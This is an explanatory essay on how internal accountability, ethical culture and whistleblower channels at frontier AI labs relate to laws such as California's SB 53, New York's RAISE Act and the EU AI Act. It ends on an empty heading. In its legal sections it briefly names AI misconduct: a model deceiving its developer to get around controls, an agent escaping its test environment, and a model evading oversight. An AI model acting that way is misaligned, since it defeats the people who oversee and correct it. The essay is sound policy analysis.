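# Internal accountability and ethical culture at AI labs as a complement to legal compliance

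## What internal accountability, ethical culture and legal compliance mean

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Statutes and courts set rules for them, and they also govern themselves through risk teams, review committees, internal audits, hotlines and boards. Every company also has habits, which determine, for example, what happens to an employee who reports an unwelcome finding. The question is whether these internal bodies and habits make anyone safer when the company already obeys the law. People in nuclear power and banking have argued over versions of that question for decades. It is fairly new for AI, and it is harder to discuss clearly because people use words like "accountability" and "culture" to mean almost anything.

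Suppose a company plans to release an AI model on Thursday. On Tuesday, an engineer reading through logs finds that her team ran one of the safety tests on a version that was three weeks old. The test measured how much the model could help someone break into a computer network. The old version passed comfortably, but the company has trained the model further since, and nobody knows whether the newer version would do worse. Rerunning the test would take four days, and no law clearly requires it.

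### Who answers to whom

Suppose the engineer tells the manager in charge of the launch, and the manager decides to go ahead on the old result. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens deliberately defines accountability narrowly: an actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the manager is the actor, and the forum could be a release committee, a chief risk officer or the board. The manager is accountable in this sense if the committee can ask why a three-week-old result should count and can hold the launch until it hears a good answer. If the manager only has to file a memo, he or she explains the decision but faces no questions, judgement or consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes the same sequence but treats debate as something that may or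 may not follow the explanation, so people at a company can give reasons that nobody debates.

Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind. Inside a company, actor and forum are paid by the same employer, so the forum's independence is a much bigger worry. Internal accountability therefore means the arrangements inside a company that make people answer for safety decisions to someone able to question, correct or stop them. A committee whose members lose their bonuses when a launch slips may have that ability only on paper. In nuclear power, *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls for large organisations to keep independent units that monitor safety work and report at a senior level. Internal auditors are further removed from the work. They are independent of the people who run the safety controls, check whether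 the controls work, and report to the board. An auditor would investigate how the wrong version got through and how many earlier tests had the same fault, rather than rerun the engineer's test.

The engineer must also choose whether to report inside the company or outside it. An internal reporting channel is a route for telling the company, such as a hotline or a named safety officer. External disclosure means telling someone outside, whether a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public. The European Union's whistleblower directive, in the chapter *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection*, distinguishes external reports to the authorities from disclosure to the public.

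Her legal protection also depends on what she reports. The directive, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Definitions* (2019), defines a "breach" as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of certain rules. Running a test on the wrong version may not qualify if no rule requires the right one. She could then have little legal protection against retaliation, meaning harm done to a worker for raising a concern. The employees who know most about hazards the law does not yet cover may have the least legal protection for reporting them, so the internal channel matters more for them.

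### Whether anyone uses the hotline

A company can have a safety officer, a committee and a hotline, and an outsider could confirm from an organisation chart that these formal arrangements exist. The chart doesn't show whether an engineer will use the hotline. The IET's *Safety culture*, a factsheet from a professional body for engineers, describes workplaces where people know about a hazard but ignore it because raising it is unlikely to lead to action and may not be welcome. If the last person who delayed a launch missed a promotion, the engineer has probably heard about it and may be reluctant to report a concern.

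Ethical culture is a name for this second layer, the shared expectations in a company about what is right to do and what happens to people who speak up about it. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi (2017), in *Regulating for ethical culture*, define it as employees' understanding of "how we do things around here in relation to ethics". They include both formal systems (codes, training, performance reviews, lines of authority) and informal ones (role models, daily norms, the stories people tell), and they stress that the message employees perceive matters more than the one management intended. They expect many employees to believe the bonus scheme when it conflicts with the code of conduct. Regulators have long worried about "check-the-box" programmes that look good on paper but that staff regard as window dressing. Symbolic compliance is the general term for having policies and offices that signal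 good conduct without changing decisions.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of ethical culture. *Ethical Culture in Organizations* (Roy, Newman and colleagues, 2023), a review of 89 journal articles, found that scholars often wrote their own. Of the two most popular questionnaires, one has 21 items and yields a single score for the overall ethical environment. The other, by Muel Kaptein, has 58 items and scores separate organisational virtues, which he drew from 150 cases of employee misconduct. These include "discussability" and "sanctionability", roughly whether people can talk about problems and whether misconduct has consequences. Two studies of "ethical culture" can therefore measure rather different things.

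Safety culture overlaps with all this but is not the same. It is the part of an organisation's culture that determines how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with speed, cost or output. The IAEA defines it more strictly, requiring that safety issues receive the attention they warrant "as an overriding priority". Treviño and colleagues note that research on ethical behaviour typically looks at cheating, lying and stealing. In the engineer's case, nobody has done any of those on Tuesday. Someone loaded the wrong file, which is a problem for safety culture. It also becomes a problem for ethical culture if on Wednesday the company decides to describe the old test publicly as a test of the model it is releasing.

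The IAEA's advisory group also split safety culture into a framework, which management builds, and the response of staff working within it. It warned that sound procedures fall short if people practise them "mechanically". For example, the engineer's company could easily have had a launch checklist with the line "network intrusion test completed", which someone could have ticked truthfully without learning anything.

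Psychological safety is a still narrower idea that applies to teams. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined it as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. Members of such a team can admit errors or object without expecting punishment or humiliation. The engineer may feel this safety among her five closest colleagues but not in the launch meeting. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal for AI developers that draws on other industries, uses "speak-up culture" for the broader condition in which employees can report risks and failures without fear of retaliation. Neither idea obliges anyone to agree with her. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Edmondson and her co-author Kerrissey list the belief that psychological safety requires such agreement among the common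 misconceptions. They say leaders should consider everyone's input but may still decide the other way.

The company can still hear the engineer out and launch on Thursday anyway. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues that permission to raise a concern does not by itself avert the outcome. What matters is whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive. The paper's example comes from software engineers who keep large online services running. They often work with an "error budget", a limit on failures that leadership accepts in advance. When a service has used up its budget, launches of new features wait. Leaders can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately onerous and requires a written review. A similar rule about test versions would have settled the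 engineer's case in advance. The paper adds that nobody can simply install a safety culture, and that such a rule works only where leadership has committed to it.

### Four ways internal arrangements relate to the law

*Public and private interactions in global environmental governance* (Perez and Karassin, 2020) divides the interactions between private and public rules into five types: incorporation, facilitation, abstention, substitution and suppression. The paper is about whole regulatory regimes. Four broader types are enough within a single company, and small changes to the engineer's case produce an example of each.

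The simplest way internal accountability can complement legal compliance is by going beyond what the law requires. Suppose a statute requires a network-intrusion test before release but doesn't specify which version of the model must be tested, while the company's own rule is that any further training voids an earlier result. If an engineer finds that the model was trained further after its test, the company's rule stops the launch, although the statute would have allowed it.

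Internal arrangements can also help companies meet their legal duties. If the law requires the company to publish an accurate summary of its tests, and the lawyers drafting it don't know that someone mixed up the versions, they will publish a false statement in good faith unless the engineer's report reaches them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) makes a similar argument that internal audit can help companies meet their risk-assessment responsibilities under a European code of practice.

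If no law mentioned network intrusion, the only pass mark left would be the one in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The framework would then stand in for the missing law. Renckens observes in *Private Governance and Public Authority* that private rules have thrived in such gaps, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* urges developers to set and document their own risk tolerance until regulators provide one. The weakness is that a company that sets its own pass mark can change it days later.

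In the remaining relation, internal accountability weakens or delays law. The company reruns the test, finds nothing wrong, and tells legislators considering a compulsory retest rule that they don't need one because its committee caught the mistake. The bill then stalls. The company may be safer than before, but its competitors, which have no such committee, carry on as they were.

One act can fit two of these descriptions. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), the political economist Neil Malhotra suggested that firms may do more than regulation requires in order to reduce support for stricter regulation later. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reports the experiments behind this idea, which involved voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek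 tougher rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a later attempt to repeat the result, which found no effect in its full sample and an effect of under two points out of 100 among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information.

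That is good reason to doubt that voluntary programmes do much to change public opinion. It is weaker evidence about officials, whose views matter more to whether a bill advances. Delay can also come with benefits. In the formal model of *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation causes delay but saves administrative costs.

### Added value, and why it is hard to see

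The legal floor is the conduct that statutes, regulations and courts already require of a company. The added value of an internal arrangement is $R_0 - R_1$, where $R_0$ is the chance of serious harm when the company only meets the legal floor, and $R_1$ is the chance when it also has the arrangement. This value isn't always positive. If engineers stop checking model versions because they assume an internal committee does, $R_1$ can be larger than $R_0$.

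The definition has three awkward consequences. Read strictly, it gives the engineer no credit for keeping the published summary accurate, because a company that meets its legal duties already has an accurate summary. Real companies comply imperfectly, so the engineer's work is still worth having, but the law was meant to deliver that safety anyway. The definition also holds the law fixed, so it does not count the committee's part in stalling a bill. Finally, the legal baseline changes over time. Treviño and colleagues recount how American sentencing guidelines began in 1991 to offer lighter penalties to companies with ethics programmes, and from 2004 also expected those programmes to promote an ethical culture. Once a law requires a hotline, only what the company does with it beyond the requirement can count as added value.

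A bigger difficulty is that nobody observes both $R_0$ and $R_1$, because the company either has the committee or it doesn't. If the committee orders the rerun and the model passes, the four days look wasted. If the model fails and the company repairs it, no attack happens, so there is no record of what the rerun prevented. If the company skips the rerun and gets lucky, the decision to skip it looks like good judgement.

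Comparing companies that have an arrangement with companies that lack it may not solve this problem, because careful companies may adopt more arrangements. In an invented example, ten careful companies each have a 5% chance of a botched launch in a given year, ten careless ones each have a 20% chance, and hotlines have no effect. If eight of the careful companies and two of the careless ones set up a hotline, the average risk is 8% among companies with a hotline and 17% among those without. A researcher comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that hotlines cut the risk by about half. The bias can also run the other way, when companies set up hotlines because they have just had a scandal.

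The effect of an ethics hotline probably depends on the company's informal culture. Ethical Systems' *The Ethics "Fix"* summarises a 2014 study by Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues of 974 employees of for-profit organisations. Formal systems such as ethics training and advice lines were associated with less deception only where employees were under strong informal pressure to break ethical standards, and made little difference where the informal culture was already sound. This is a correlation in one study, but if it holds up, the companies most willing to build such systems may gain the least from them.

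An outsider also can't assess a company's ethical culture just by asking the company about it. Treviño and colleagues point out that people deliberately hide misconduct, bad news does not easily reach senior managers, and those managers almost certainly view their company's ethics more favorably than their staff do. The IAEA's advisory group expected everyone in the nuclear industry to reply "But this is what we do already" when they read its description of a good safety culture.

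So the evidence is indirect. Older hazardous industries have long records and many sites to compare, but they are different industries. The evidence on frontier developers themselves consists of company documents, outside ratings, surveys and interviews of staff, cases of employees who objected or left, and records of particular release decisions and incidents.

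## What the law requires of frontier AI companies and what it leaves to them

In September 2025, California's governor signed the first American state law aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier AI models, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, repeat much of its wording. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets broad duties for companies with the most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to meet those duties, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers severe risks.

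In early December 2026 the Californian and European rules apply, while those of New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who it covers | What the company must publish | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; a report with each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
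| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | As in New York | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and risk reports where safety requires them | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

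### Disclosure laws in three states

The three states use training computation as a rough proxy for a model's capability. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. If it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer". Most of the heavier duties fall on large developers, but smaller ones must still publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what happens to a smaller one that ignores these duties.

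SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten topics. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow from those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the company's internal governance. The California Legislature did not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are enough. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results.

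The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A model that gave slightly harmful medical advice to a million people would fall outside the definition, however much harm it did in total.

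New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The amended law is close to SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and consider extra reporting requirements, so New York's requirements could become stricter without a new statute.

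Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire independent auditors. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), companies must file a disclosure statement with the state and protect whistleblowers from January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements take effect a year later. The firm also argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere.

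The Illinois auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The audit is a real check on whether a company does what it has written down. But the auditor assesses compliance with the act, whose requirements centre on a framework the company writes itself, so a company with an undemanding framework could get an audit that finds no faults. The audit requirement does not begin until 2028, so nobody can yet say how thorough the audits will be.

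### The European rules

Companies that offer models with "systemic risk" in the EU must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

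The duties began in August 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. These fines can be much larger than American ones. For a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million.

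A July 2026 regulation postponed most of the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The postponement covers only the high-risk chapter, so it does not affect the duties on frontier models.

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to adopt a safety framework, complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and send the AI Office a detailed Model Report. It also agrees to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

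### Rules that reach inside the company

Most of SB 53 is about documents, but one chapter protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting or silence them by contract. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground can protect a report about conduct that is legal.

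If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to an action against her, such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A court considering a temporary order in her favour must also weigh the chilling effect on her colleagues.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can make reports anonymously. Every month, the company must tell the person who made a report the status of its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in a report.

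That meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability, with the board as the forum. The directors must receive the reports, but the California Legislature did not require them to question anyone or act on what they read. The million-dollar penalty also does not apply to a company that fails to run the channel, although an employee may be able to sue over it.

Illinois copied California's provisions on protected reports and the anonymous channel almost word for word but omitted its rules on proof and temporary court orders. Auditors under the Illinois act must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its duties. To do this seriously, they will have to ask whether a safety officer has ever been able to delay anything. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section and requires no internal channel.

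The European Code is the most detailed about company structure, and it separates four jobs. A board committee oversees how the company manages systemic risk. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and may not also run research or product development. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, tells the board whether the whole system is adequate. Under this arrangement, the person responsible for the engineer's network-intrusion test would not be the person whose launch depended on it. The European Commission presumes that a company with all four has allocated responsibility properly, though other structures may also qualify. Boards must also check that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

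Signatories also promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The Code gives examples of what would indicate one: anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, appropriate action on reports, and no retaliation against anyone who informs the authorities about systemic risks. Because these examples are joined by "and/or", a company could probably meet the commitment without all of them. The AI Office would also probably struggle to prove that a culture was unhealthy unless there was a clear case of retaliation or nobody had used the reporting hotline in years.

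Since 2 August 2026, the protections of the EU's Whistleblower Directive have automatically applied to reports of AI Act breaches, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, cautions that some member states may lag in applying them. The Directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, and it requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up internal reporting channels. People who would rather report outside their company can use the AI Office's online tool. The Office has committed to acknowledging reports within seven working days and giving feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

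This covers more people than SB 53 does, though only for reports of breaches. An engineer working in San Francisco for an American company may also find it hard to rely on European law.

### Older laws that apply to any company

Employees outside SB 53's protected group can rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves intact. The section forbids retaliation against any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a public authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It covers far more people than SB 53 but fewer kinds of concern. A product engineer could report that the company had lied in its published risk summary, but would have much weaker protection for reporting that a truthful summary described something reckless.

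General law protects employees more broadly in the other two states. Illinois already protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law has a similar rule that also covers many independent contractors, which partly makes up for what the RAISE Act lacks. The gap in protection is therefore widest in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered.

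Directors also have a duty of oversight under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. The state's courts developed this duty in a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996. Shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to set up a system for bringing serious risks to the board's attention, or who set one up and then consciously ignored it. Such suits rarely succeed, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. The company argued that it had followed food-safety regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court answered that this did not show that the board itself had any system for monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that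 made only ice cream.

Two years later the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. The case settled before trial for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

A court could plausibly call model safety mission critical for a company that sells little besides AI models. SB 53's quarterly briefings would then make it hard for directors who have received written warnings to argue that they didn't know. *Marchand* is also a rare case in which judges treated regulatory compliance and board-level accountability as separate and required both. But the duty exists to protect the company and its shareholders, and the public benefits only indirectly. Delaware judges have also been reluctant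 to extend it from illegal conduct to lawful business risks. A board that discusses a lawful risk and decides to accept it is probably safe from this kind of suit.

A company that lists its shares takes on further duties. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, whether they tell a manager or the government. It also requires the board's audit committee to have a way to receive anonymous complaints about accounting. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a person whose original information leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive between 10% and 30% of the money. Even before a listing, a company may not use a confidentiality agreement or any other means to obstruct someone who wants to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible securities violation. All these rules concern fraud and investor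 protection, so they help with safety mainly when a company has misled investors about it.

A federal law on AI whistleblowers would fill much of the remaining gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a security vulnerability, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

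### What companies still decide for themselves

The most important decision left to the company is whether a model is safe enough to release. None of the three state acts requires a safety licence for a model, sets a minimum safety standard or lets an official stop a launch because the model is too dangerous. A large developer could find that its model gives substantial help with cyberattacks, report this in the published summary, follow its own framework and still release the model. The acts leave other law in place, so the company might face a negligence suit, but only after someone had been harmed. Companies have less freedom in Europe, where the AI Office can order them to reduce a risk. A company that follows the Code still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk there, but it has to justify them.

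Companies also decide how to handle most of what goes wrong. The state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If thieves copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody had been hurt yet, the company would owe no incident report under any of the three acts, although a signatory of the European Code would have five days to tell the AI Office. If an AI agent got out of its test environment because of a badly configured network and an engineer shut it down within the hour, that would probably not count as an incident in any of the three states either. The Code comes closer to covering such near misses, because one can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report.

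SB 53 does not protect many of the people who might notice a hazard. Its covered employees probably don't include a researcher who trains models but isn't responsible for managing their risks, a contractor who reads thousands of a model's answers, or someone in finance who sees the safety team's budget shrink. Even covered employees get no protection from SB 53 for going to a journalist or an outside evaluator, since neither is on its list of recipients. The company largely decides how to treat all these people when they raise concerns about a lawful but dangerous practice.

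The law covers models least when a company uses them only internally. The state laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer can use a new model for its own coding and research for months before it must publish a report. During that time, its framework must still address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how the company reviews its assessments before using a model extensively. The company must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the company can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, but in New York the state office must agree to the change.

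Three months is a long time if models are improving quickly, and by then the company may already depend on the model. Under the European Code, companies are supposed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the full assessment and the Model Report are tied to the model going on the market. It is therefore mainly up to a company's own committees whether hundreds of its own staff can start using a powerful new model before then.

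Legal duties and internal accountability still overlap, as the engineer's three-week-old test result shows. No statute specifies which version of a model a company must test. But suppose her employer is a large developer in California whose published framework commits it to rerunning dangerous-capability tests after any further training. SB 53 requires the company to comply with its own framework, which makes this self-imposed rule legally binding. Launching on the old result would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The engineer tests models for catastrophic risks, so she is probably a covered employee and could report the violation through the anonymous channel that the law requires. The company would then have to share her report with its directors within the quarter.

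The company may be able to get out of its commitment by amending the framework on Wednesday, launching on Thursday and publishing the change, with a justification, up to 30 days later. A cautious lawyer would have kept the promise vague from the start, writing that the company "considers" retesting "where appropriate". The law could therefore discourage firm public commitments, because a company that makes them takes on more legal risk than a competitor that doesn't. Some companies may instead keep the strict rule in an internal handbook, where it could stop Thursday's launch only if someone inside the company enforced it.

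## Why internal accountability might add safety, and why it might not

People who enforce a company's own safety rules may have to go against the wishes of those who pay them. Scholars of regulation have argued for more than forty years about when to expect them to do so. The case for relying on internal accountability is that insiders see hazards first, laws lag behind technology, no statute can list every hazard, and many safety decisions come down to judgement. All four premises are plausible, but critics have a good objection to each.

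### Insiders see hazards first

Some of the most vivid evidence for this comes from drug factories. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) draws on a research programme that included interviews with more than 200 senior executives at 50 multinational companies. At one Australian plant, inspectors from the American parent company came twice a year without warning, usually in a team of three, and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. An executive at another company told Braithwaite that its officers were told to answer a government inspector's questions and volunteer nothing, while the company's own compliance staff could "ask anyone anything and expect an answer".

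Insiders can also test staff covertly. One manager suspected that his laboratory staff, who were used to seeing full-strength results, would assume a reading of 80% was an error and record 100%. He began mixing weak samples in with the normal ones to see whether anyone noticed. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do that. A frontier developer could run a similar check on its evaluators by giving them a model with a known dangerous capability.

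But a company that investigates itself has a conflict of interest. Braithwaite conceded that companies may be more able than governments to police themselves, but no more willing. He thought a voluntary programme would stop violations that cost the company money or didn't affect its profits, and a few that were profitable in the short term. He expected companies to commonly ignore recommendations that would cost them more than short-term profits.

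Companies may also avoid looking for problems they would have to fix. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to study its own operations. The study has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million, so it is worth $100,000 on average, and the firm will go ahead if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a problem the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million fixing, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm has a reason to skip the study. A developer that has promised to hold back any model that fails a dangerous-capability test has a similar reason to test less thoroughly.

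The usual reply is to separate the people who look for problems from the people who lose out when problems are found. In the drug companies Braithwaite studied, compliance staff generally won promotion by finding and correcting problems. At some American firms, the quality control director signed a decision on each batch, and only the company president could overrule it, in writing. Braithwaite expected presidents to do so rarely, because losing one batch mattered little to them, while being personally responsible for injuring customers would matter a great deal. This part of his argument transfers poorly to frontier AI, because a lab releases far fewer flagship models than a drug company makes batches, and its chief executive cares a great deal about when each one launches.

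Braithwaite also wanted the law to require a compliance director to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the compliance group, and to make failing to do so a crime. SB 53 is much milder, since staff reports go to the company's own directors and officers.

### Rules lag behind the technology

A general rule has to work for every company it covers, so each can object to the draft. Braithwaite pointed out that when researchers identify a new industrial carcinogen, years can pass while officials redraft the rule to satisfy very different industries. A single company can change its own rule at once, without worrying about setting a precedent for others. Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this thinking to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, arguing that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules. They still think governments should regulate AI by requiring companies to manage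 its risks.

The danger is that internal rules, which are quick to adopt, make slower public regulation seem unnecessary. In the mid-1980s, a whistleblower in the US defence department exposed fraud, overbilling and kickbacks among military contractors. Fifty-five contractors then agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers. Krawiec describes this in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* as a "largely successful effort to fend off federal regulators". If a law would have worked better, the delay harmed the public in ways that no company's records show.

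The same episode also supplies a reply, because the contractors' voluntary scheme became a prototype for law. Its representatives testified before the commission drafting the 1991 sentencing guidelines, and the guidelines closely resembled the scheme. Similarly, several AI developers published safety frameworks before California made them compulsory. The reply is only partial, because business groups had lobbied hard for the part of the guidelines that rewarded compliance programmes, and companies that write the prototype can shape the law to suit themselves.

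### No statute can list every hazard

Braithwaite found that the internal rules of the companies he studied always covered a wider range of hazards than government rules did. Coglianese and Lazer explain when a government should make use of this wider coverage. A government can tell companies which equipment or methods to use, which works well if the companies are alike and their technology is stable. It can set a result they must achieve, if officials can measure the result cheaply. If neither condition holds, the best option may be management-based regulation, which requires companies to study their own hazards, plan how to control them and, in most versions, carry out the plan.

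One of their cases is American meat plants, where government inspectors used to "poke and sniff" carcasses, a method that rarely detects bacteria. Under rules issued in 1996, each plant must map its process, find the points where it can control contamination, set a limit at each point, monitor it and correct any failure. The plant doesn't need advance approval for its plan, but the government can later find it inadequate.

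Frontier AI seems to meet both of their conditions for this approach. Models and safeguards change from one release to the next, and nobody can wait for catastrophes to happen in order to measure their risk. SB 53 is largely a management-based law, since it requires large developers to write a framework and follow it. It is weaker than Braithwaite's proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which companies would write their own rules but an agency would send back any that were too lax. California has no official with that job.

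A company that designs its own controls can design ones that are only for show. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society considers them proper. These structures bring legitimacy and resources, and the organisation keeps them separate from its daily work. This can happen without anyone lying. A developer might set up a safety committee because investors, recruits and legislators expect one, and then make launch decisions exactly as it did before.

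Lauren Edelman, who studied how employers responded to American civil rights law, extended the idea to legal compliance. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* recounts that the law banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers decided what it meant and measured their own compliance. In her later work, Edelman argued that judges often accept the resulting policies and offices as evidence of compliance. If courts did the same with AI safety frameworks, symbolic compliance would satisfy the law as well as the public.

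Krawiec's version is about incentives. Under the sentencing guidelines she examined, an "effective" compliance programme could cut a fine by up to 60%. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme, and a court can't easily tell after an offence whether it worked. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore set up such a programme just to reduce its fine, while honest companies have to pay for the same structures whether they need them or not. Regulators may do no better than courts. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government report which found that inspectors, though present in every meat plant, typically lacked the expertise to judge the plants' safety plans.

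Defenders can answer that this is mainly an argument against giving legal credit for paperwork. Krawiec herself doesn't doubt that most managers are sincere, and she doesn't think compliance programmes are inherently bad. An office set up for show can also acquire real power. Braithwaite observed that chief executives can't safely keep antagonising important groups of their own staff, so a compliance group with a senior head and access to outside directors is hard to ignore.

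Some controls are harder to adopt just for show. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that a policy of reviewing an AI system's decisions cannot be enough, and that technical limits must restrict what the system can do. Similarly, in the case of the engineer's out-of-date test, the company's release software could block any model version that lacked a test result, so that nobody would need the courage to object.

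### Many safety choices are matters of judgement

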